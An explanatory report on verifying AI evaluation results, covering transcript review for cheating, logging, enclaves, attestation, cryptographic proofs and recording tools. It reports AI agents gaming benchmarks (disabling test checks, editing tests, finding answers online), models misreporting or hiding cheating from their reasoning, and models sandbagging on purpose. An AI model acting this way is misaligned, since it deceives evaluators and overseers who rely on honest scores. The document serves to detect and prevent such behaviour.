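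Software can search the rest. Dubois and colleagues first looked for refusals with keywords such as "sorry", but models refused in too many different ways. They then used a second language model as a scanner to read each transcript and assign it to a category. Some scanners begin doing the task instead of grading it, and some report things that are not in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner cite the relevant passage and having people check a sample of its results, including transcripts it did not flag. They also advise repeating these checks whenever the evaluator changes the scanner's model. For very long runs, *Transect* (2026) turns the transcript into an account of the agent's activities with links to the original passages, so that a person can check a label without reading everything.

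Searching transcripts can reveal a benchmark flaw only if an agent ran into it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) explains that a transcript can show an agent gaining access to the correct answers. If no agent looked for them, the transcripts won't show that they were exposed, and a reviewer has to find the flaw in the code.

### CAISI's search for cheating

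NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had too many old transcripts to read by hand. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system it built instead:

1. CAISI writes a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count, and adds a category for anything else.
2. Three reviewer models each receive this list, the full transcript, the original score and the intended solution.
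3. Each reviewer names any cheating it finds, cites the messages, gives a reason and rates its confidence from 1 to 10.
4. The system averages the ratings and reports cases with an average of 5 or more.

CAISI arrived at this design by trial and error. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the reviewers could not reliably tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI added the score. The reviewers also mistook unusual but legitimate solutions for cheating until CAISI gave them the intended solution. CAISI deliberately made the early reviewers overzealous, because people could discard false alarms but would never see the cases the reviewers missed.

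Hamin and Edelman report how often cheating led to a successful result:

| Benchmark | Form of cheating | Share of runs, as a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking challenges | Finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashing the target server without using the assigned flaw | 4.8% |

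These averages hide large differences between models and tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran each of five models once on 498 tasks. All five cases of gaming the tests came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so the rate was 1% for that model and zero for the other four. On CVE-Bench, which had only 15 tasks, several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks, so fixing a few tasks would probably remove most of the cheating.

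Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, also without success.

People confirmed every successful case, so the main uncertainty is how many cases the reviewers missed. The rates come from models released up to 2025 and depend heavily on the benchmark. NIST reports that the evaluation company Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked their access to Hugging Face, where many of the benchmarks were available.

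### UK AISI's study of attempted cheating

The July 2026 study by UK AISI covers newer models and counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. An automated monitor, itself a language model, read the reasoning and actions from runs of the institute's hacking challenges. Nobody had told the models to cheat, and all five tried to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from the study's charts:

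| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 is 67 of 475 runs, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among OpenAI's three models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. The institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that the details of training matter more.

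These rates look far higher than CAISI's, but the two studies tested different models on different tasks, and CAISI's table counts only cheating that produced a success. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a measurement of ability. It knows of no successful cheating remaining in its published results but acknowledges that its monitor may miss cases.

In the institute's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which may sometimes have been an honest misunderstanding.

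The models' private reasoning was also unreliable evidence of cheating. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides for each action whether to reason. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A record that contains only the agent's explanations would therefore miss much of the cheating. The tool calls are better evidence because they show what the agent did.

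Once an evaluator can detect cheating, it needs a rule for scoring it. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if they are rare, and adding a judge that marks them as failures if they are common. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much scores can differ between the two rules, so the manifest should specify one before the run. The task's instructions must also match the rule. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had forbidden agents to look up any further information about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code legitimate. Rewriting such instructions made the tasks fairer and reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

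### Who may read the logs

Published transcripts let outsiders find errors that the operator missed. After users discovered that agents on SWE-bench could read later fixes in the project's history, they could use the public logs to check which leaderboard results were affected. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI allowed it. The benchmark's documentation had not made the preferred setting clear.

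But the log of an adversarial evaluation may contain working attacks. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's department for innovation, recommends transparency by default with three levels of detail. Applied to the 500 tasks, they might look like this:

| Reader | What the laboratory releases |
|---|---|
| Public | Manifest digest, root digest, settings, totals with their uncertainty, and a general description of the attacks |
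| Government bodies and independent overseers | Sensitive methods and transcripts, under controlled access |
| The agent's developers | Detailed findings, including the weaknesses they need to repair |

When evaluators must withhold a dataset, ISED advises them to explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps to publish invented examples. If a dataset is less dangerous, they can publish part of it and keep the rest private, because developers may train later models on anything public.

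The root digest is useful even when nobody outside the laboratory can read the log. In a dispute two years later, the laboratory can give an auditor the relevant entries with their 640-byte proofs, and the auditor can confirm that the entries existed when the laboratory published the root. Removing an employee's name from an entry would change its digest, so the recorder should hash sensitive fields separately, each with its own random value. The laboratory can then hide one field and still prove the others. Access keys should never enter the log, since anyone who could read it could use them.

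The laboratory should keep the log for at least as long as anyone relies on the score. Old logs can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for at the time. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, it could not have discovered the January 2026 break-in that August. Logs with dangerous or personal content are a liability if they leak, so the laboratory can encrypt each one with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends.

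### What official guidance asks for

The main US guidance is voluntary. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

The International Network's document builds on that draft and gives more detail about records. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs and note every change they make to prompts or settings while preparing the test, including why they made it and how it affected the results. It also recommends recording which settings they discarded and whether the model's safeguards were on. It does not call for a signed approval, a hash chain or a public register of runs, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still be unable to prove that nobody had altered the log.

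The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further for developers that sign its safety chapter. An appendix to that chapter requires them to show that their evaluations are reproducible and internally and externally valid, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A developer can hardly show that a result is reproducible without recording the code and settings that produced it. The chapter also asks developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

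Developers must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model tried to cheat as often as GPT-5.4 did in UK AISI's study, five samples would have about a 53% chance of including an attempt. At the 0.3% rate that CAISI found on Cybench, the chance would be about 1.5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need about 1,000 to have a 95% chance of finding cheating that rare.

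## Proving a run to people who do not trust its operator

The laboratory in the 500-task example could invent a whole log, with plausible transcripts, a valid hash chain and a score of 92%. Sending digests to outsiders during the run makes this harder but does not rule it out, because the laboratory controls every machine that writes a record. People who do not trust the laboratory need evidence that it could not have produced alone.

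There are four main ways to get such evidence. A second party can repeat the run. The laboratory can run the evaluation in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a computer that can sign a statement of what software it loaded. The laboratory can also publish a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct, or use a recording tool that gets its signatures from an outside service.

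| Method | What readers must trust | What can stay secret | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second party repeats the run | The second party | Nothing from the second party | About as much as the original run |
| TEE | The chip maker, the enclave's software and whoever approved the test | The model from the testers, and the tests from the laboratory | A few per cent on well-configured graphics processors |
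| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics, the proof software and whoever approved the test | The model's weights | Minutes of computing per token, even for small models |
| Recording tool | The signing service and the author's own machine | The data and the detailed results | Very little |

### Repeating the run

A second party with the manifest, the model and enough machines can run the same 500 tasks and compare the results. The main obstacle is secrecy. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret. If the laboratory will not release its weights and the red team will not release its tasks, neither can run the test alone.

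Published code also often fails to run. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four security conferences. Only 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and only 44% of those materials ran, so about 18% of the papers had working code. A manifest that pins the whole environment should raise that share.

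Even with identical code, a language model may give different replies in the two runs. Methods such as *DiFR* (2025) can check a model's output despite this variation. One general approach is to feed the recorded prompts and replies through a second copy of the model and check whether that copy could plausibly have chosen each recorded token. This is faster than generating new replies because a model can process a finished text all at once.

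The second party can also repeat only part of the run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies to AI an old auditing method in which the operator commits to its records before the checker picks a random sample. Suppose the agent withstood only 420 attacks and the laboratory altered 40 results to reach 460. Repeating 50 random tasks would give the second party about a 99% chance of including at least one altered result, or 19% if the laboratory had altered only two. The laboratory must publish the root digest of its log before it learns which tasks are in the sample. Otherwise, it could correct those entries before the check.

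### How an enclave identifies its software

An enclave lets an outsider check software on a machine that somebody else controls, through a process called remote attestation. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.

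When the enclave starts, each layer of software computes the digest of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs these digests, called measurements. It also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the company that owns the machine cannot simply read the memory.

Before sending any data, the outsider checks the chip's certificate and compares the measurements with those of the software it expects. It also supplies a random number that must appear in the signed statement, which prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. The statement includes a public key that the enclave has just created. Only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with this key.

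The build must be reproducible for outsiders to link the measurements to source code they have read, as with the images in a manifest. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed source, so everyone has to trust Intel or AMD for those.

### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies remote attestation to AI safety tests. In its design, the model provider keeps its weights secret, and the auditor shares its code and data only with a regulator. The provider and the auditor don't have to trust each other or the company whose machines they use. In the 500-task example, the red team would be the auditor and the laboratory would be the model provider.

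1. **Boot measurement.** The enclave starts from a publicly known software image and creates a new pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement that contains the image's measurements and the new public key, and the enclave publishes it.
2. **Loading the model.** The laboratory checks the statement, encrypts the model for this enclave and sends it. The enclave decrypts the model inside its protected memory.
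3. **Loading the audit.** The red team makes the same checks and sends its encrypted code and tasks. The laboratory cannot read them, and the red team cannot read the model.
4. **Sandboxed execution.** The enclave creates a sandbox inside itself and runs the audit code against the model there. The sandbox is meant to stop either side's code from altering the enclave's own program.
5. **One aggregate result.** The audit code returns a single result, such as the share of attacks withstood. Individual prompts and replies stay inside.
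6. **Attestation.** The enclave computes the digests of the model and the audit package. The hardware signs a statement that ties both digests, and the enclave's own measurements, to the result.
7. **Publication.** The enclave sends the result and the attestation to a transparency log, then shuts down.
8. **Later check.** Another enclave serves the model to users. It downloads the published attestations and compares the digest of the model it has loaded with the audited one. If they differ, it shuts down. If they match, it signs a statement for each reply that contains the model's digest, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

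The attestation in step 6 can be written as

A = Sign(P ‖ H(M) ‖ H(C, D) ‖ R)

where Sign is the hardware's signature, P the enclave's measurements, M the model, C the audit code, D the audit data and R the result. H and ‖ mean the same as in the earlier formulas, but D here is not the manifest digest.

Unlike this formula, the paper's pseudocode signs only the digests of the model and the audit, then publishes R separately. An operator who controlled the network could replace R with another score without invalidating the signature. According to the paper's text, the attestation binds the result, so this is probably a slip in the listing, but an implementation needs to include R in the signed data.

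Step 8 lets a customer check that each reply came from the audited model. With a signed score alone, a laboratory could test a cautious model and then serve customers a different one. A customer who receives a harmful reply can also show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed a problem.

The design has an optional preparation step for models too large for the audit enclave. An enclave compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) and signs a statement that links the compressed model to the original. The provider can then audit the compressed version and serve the original. The statement proves where the compressed model came from, but the two models may behave differently, so the audit result is only an approximation for the original.

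### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU's exam questions, XSum's news articles to summarise, and ToxicChat's user messages, some of which try to provoke harmful replies. For comparison, they ran the compressed model without an enclave and an uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU).

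| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct exam answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's table implies that running in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running on a GPU. The paper's stated figure of 21.7 times covers only the switch from a GPU to an ordinary processor without an enclave ($0.12 to $2.61). Adding the enclave reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine, part of which had to stay reserved for the host.

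It also matters which version of the model the auditor tests. The compressed model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the exam than the uncompressed model on the GPU. The two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could process at once, so compression may not explain the whole gap.

All three benchmarks consist of single prompts, whereas the 500-task evaluation needs virtual machines, attack programs and a simulated mail server. An attestation for the model's enclave would not cover these. The laboratory would have to run everything that can affect the score in attested environments, or readers would still have to trust the laboratory about the parts that ran elsewhere.

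### What GPU enclaves have changed

Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with GPU enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, but the overhead measured since then is much lower. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends an enclave to the GPU. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it became generally available on the H100 in June 2024 and now also covers the H200 and the newer Blackwell GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss in throughput on the H100, which shrank as inputs and batches grew.

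When the prototype was built, GPU enclaves also could not span several GPUs, which ruled out many large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still described this as a limitation. Two months later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported tests of the same models with protection on and off, on a machine with eight B200 GPUs and encrypted links between them. With protection on, a model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

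These low figures require careful configuration, since standard software lost 30–40% in some set-ups. Reply length also affected the loss, which in one series of tests on eight GPUs was 14% for replies of 256 tokens but about 1% for replies of 2,048. Protecting a multiple-choice test could therefore cause a proportionally larger loss than protecting a test with long replies.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits if the reported slowdown is small. NVIDIA's measurements agree with theirs, but NVIDIA sells the hardware. Asad and Grunseid measured speed, excluding the time for attestation and for starting the enclave, and did not test whether the protection works. They also used a single machine. A very large model may need several, and NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the fastest network route between GPUs in different machines. But for models that fit on one machine,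 speed is no longer a good reason to avoid enclaves.

### OpenMined's enclave pilots

OpenMined, which develops the approval software PySyft, has tested enclaves with AI companies and government institutes. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al., 2024) describes a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. It showed that the process could work, but neither side had a real secret to protect.

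In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in an enclave with one H100 GPU on Google's cloud. The tests, which no model had processed before, came from a private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, handled the prompts and assessed the replies. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

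The main aim was to keep the prompts out of Google's later training data. The evaluators could not have done this through Google's ordinary interface, which receives every prompt in readable form.

Trask and colleagues, several of whom work for the organisations in this pilot, describe in *Double Blind Evals* where it fell short of their design. In that design, each side reviews the other's code, and a tool checks that any hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. Google's code for running the model contained proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace. AVERI therefore could not inspect or check all of it, and knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys.

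Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. This weakens the usual argument for an enclave, which is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break it, because here the cloud company is the party that the evaluators need protection from. An independent cloud and an independent verification service would strengthen the evidence.

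The enclave also did not prove a final score, because AVERI's staff decrypted the model's replies and judged them outside it. The paper reports no results for the model. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can combine a secret model and secret prompts in practice, but weaker evidence that a reader can verify a published score without trusting either organisation. Trask and colleagues say the main difficulty is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing cost.

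### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret information behind it. A zk-SNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that is quick to check and that the prover sends in a single message. For an evaluation, the laboratory would publish a commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It would then prove, without anyone having to trust a chip maker, that this model gave each reply and that the scoring rule, applied to those replies, gave the published score.

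South and colleagues applied this idea to AI evaluations in their 2024 paper, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, calls that paper foundational. The review found no commercial product among the four vendors it examined and says the method needs more research before anyone can use it for frontier models.

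The difficulty is the cost of producing the proofs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives 150 seconds per token for zkPyTorch, a proof system tested on an 8-billion-weight model, while *DiFR* gives 2,646 seconds per token for a system by Chen and colleagues. Suppose an evaluation has 500 replies of 100 tokens each, or 50,000 tokens. With one machine working at the published speeds, the times would be roughly as follows:

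| Method | Model | Time for 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPU without protection | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 minutes |
| Enclave in Attestable Audits | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | 7.5 hours |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | 87 days |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 4.2 years |

The researchers used different hardware, so only the large differences are meaningful. A third system, zkLLM, needs about 13 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. Estimates for a whole reply depend on how the system is used. *DiFR* cites a calculation that multiplies this time by 2,000 for a 2,000-token reply and gets 18 days, but *Toward Web 4.0* treats a similar time as covering a whole 2,048-token sequence. The shorter time may be achievable if the laboratory generates the reply normally and then proves a single pass over the finished text. Even then, 500 replies would take more than four days.

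Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs about the outcome of a model's training that take 41–59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. Those proofs need only one pass through the model and do not cover a benchmark run, so these figures cannot be compared directly with those in the table.

According to *zkComposer* (2026), proof systems save time by using less precise numbers and approximating some of the model's functions. The proof may then apply to a slightly different model from the one customers use, as with the compressed model in Attestable Audits. An agent evaluation would also need proofs for the shell commands, the mail server and the scorer. Without them, readers would have to trust the laboratory for those parts.

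A valid proof also does not show that the committed weights are a real, useful model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites a "Hollow-LLM" attack by Gong, Liu and Li, which uses computationally trivial weights against this kind of verification. A reader therefore needs some other way to link the commitment to the model the laboratory sells.

### Sealing the author's own run

Recording tools add much less overhead because the author runs the experiment as usual. Keita and Homan's tool, K-Veritas, starts the author's program and monitors it from outside. It hashes the source files before and after the run, captures everything the program prints, extracts the reported scores and samples processor, memory and GPU use.

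At the end, K-Veritas combines all this into one digest and sends it to an outside service, which signs it with a key the author never has. The service does not receive the data or the scores. K-Veritas also registers every run made with it, including failed ones, so an author cannot present one of ten recorded runs as the only attempt.

Keita and Homan state that K-Veritas cannot stop an author who tampers with the operating system or the hardware, or who makes runs without the tool. Altering K-Veritas itself may be an easier attack. The signing service receives only a digest, so an altered copy might send the digest of an invented record. To prevent this, the service would need a reliable way to recognise an unaltered copy.

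The tool also records what a program prints but doesn't check whether it is true, so a script could print a score of 92% without testing anything. The hardware readings are meant to expose such a script, because real training should keep a GPU busy. They are less useful for an evaluation that calls a model on another company's servers, since the author's machine spends most of its time waiting.

The signature on a record proves only that nobody changed it afterwards, so a reader has to judge whether the record is complete. One published record covers a training run of 2 hours and 23 minutes (8,580 seconds) but contains 7,200 hardware samples, although the tool is supposed to take one every second. The tool may keep only a limited number of samples.

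K-Veritas can record every agent action of a chosen type in a hash chain before it takes effect. This is stronger than asking an agent to keep its own log, because such an action cannot happen without an entry as long as the recording code works. The laboratory could combine K-Veritas with an enclave to protect the recording code from the machine's owner.

#### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that produces a signed record of how a model was trained. Others can use the record to check whether a particular text was in the training data. This matters for evaluation because a model may have seen the test questions during training.

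Storing every version of the weights would take too much space. The system instead computes a small fingerprint of the weights at each training step, together with digests of the data. It then repeats a random 1% of the steps and checks that the declared training program gives the same result. If a trainer cheats in k steps, the chance that the system repeats at least one of them is

P = 1 − 0.99ᵏ

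This is 63% for 100 steps and 95% for 300. For a model with 2 billion weights, the record slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by up to 11%. Liu and Sharma have not tested it on larger models.

The data check looks for exact token sequences, so it would probably miss a reworded test question. The faster version of the system also relies on a disguised recording program that the trainer must not be able to imitate or alter. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and it is weaker than the mathematical guarantees in the rest of their design.

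Their public leaderboard can show verified training runs and record an evaluation's inputs and outputs, but it does not verify the scoring. A listed model could therefore have a genuine training record and a false score. The laboratory could use Training Witnesses to support a claim that its agent had never seen the red team's 500 tasks, but it would need another method to prove the 92% figure.

### Attacks on enclaves and trust in chip makers

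An enclave's signature is only as reliable as the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks. Some researchers have inferred secrets from patterns in encrypted memory. Others have broken into protected virtual machines by sending them malicious interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle an event. A third group used memory aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same location.

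These attacks weaken the claim that a cloud company needs the chip maker's help to defeat an enclave. If the hardware has an unrepaired flaw, whoever controls the host may be able to defeat the enclave alone. The tested laboratory should therefore not host the enclave in its own building, because it has a motive to defeat it and would have physical access.

Manufacturers can repair some flaws with new firmware. Attestations include the firmware version, so outsiders can reject a machine that lacks the repair. But an old attestation may come from a machine that was vulnerable at the time. Readers should see the firmware version next to the score so they can check whether someone has since found a flaw in it.

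Repeating the audit on enclaves from different manufacturers would reduce the dependence on one company. If AMD, Intel and Amazon hardware all sign the same score, an attacker would have to defeat all three to forge it. But the model and the tests would then be in three places, and breaking one enclave would be enough to leak them. This is not a problem if the model and the tests are both public.

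Even a perfect enclave does not protect the score from the code inside it. The enclave's measurements describe the software that loaded at the start, so they would not reveal a later change unless the designers added further checks. Trask and colleagues suggest that an enclave could stop automatically if a model altered its harness or sandbox, because the digest would no longer match, but this would require those checks. If an agent used an exploit like BenchJack's to change its own test results, the enclave would sign the false score.

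### Secret tests that outsiders cannot judge

An enclave would also sign the result of a worthless test, such as a program that gave every model a score of 95%. In Attestable Audits, the regulator reads the code and decides whether to approve it, so the public has to trust the regulator's judgement.

The red team can reduce this problem by publishing the scorer and keeping only the tasks secret. An independent reviewer can sign an approval record for the rest. When the tasks are no longer useful, the red team can publish them too, and anyone can then check them against the digest in the old attestation.

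Trask and colleagues propose checking that hidden code calls only approved functions. This can stop a hidden scorer from copying the model's weights to the internet, but it cannot show that the scorer is fair, because harmless functions such as addition and comparison are enough to calculate a wrong score.

### Models available only through an interface

Many developers let outsiders send prompts to a model but do not let them run it themselves. An enclave around the harness can then prove which prompts the harness sent and which replies came back, but not which model produced the replies. *Trusting What You Cannot See* notes that behavioural tests cannot confirm that a model is the expected version. A developer could send the evaluator's requests to a more careful model than the one its customers use.

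To rule this out, the developer has to run the model itself in an enclave or supply a proof of its computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that several companies already serve models from enclaves, so enclaves are a practical option for at least some models. In the 500-task evaluation, the judge model belongs to another company, so the laboratory could put its own agent in an enclave and still be unable to prove which judge graded the transcripts.

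### Models that underperform on purpose

A model may do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Schnabl and colleagues cite work by van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models can do this strategically. An enclave would still record the low score accurately and sign it. Proving that customers receive the same model does not solve this, because the model may behave differently when it is not being tested.

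This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where a developer benefits from a low score. A second party repeating the run would probably not expose sandbagging, since it would use the same tasks.

Enclaves can still help evaluators look for sandbagging, because they allow tests that require the weights. Trask and colleagues mention methods that examine or change a model's internal activity. An evaluator could also train a copy of the model further inside the enclave and see whether its score rises sharply. The developer would have to approve the code for these tests, which is riskier than approving a list of prompts, because code that can read the weights could also leak them through its results.
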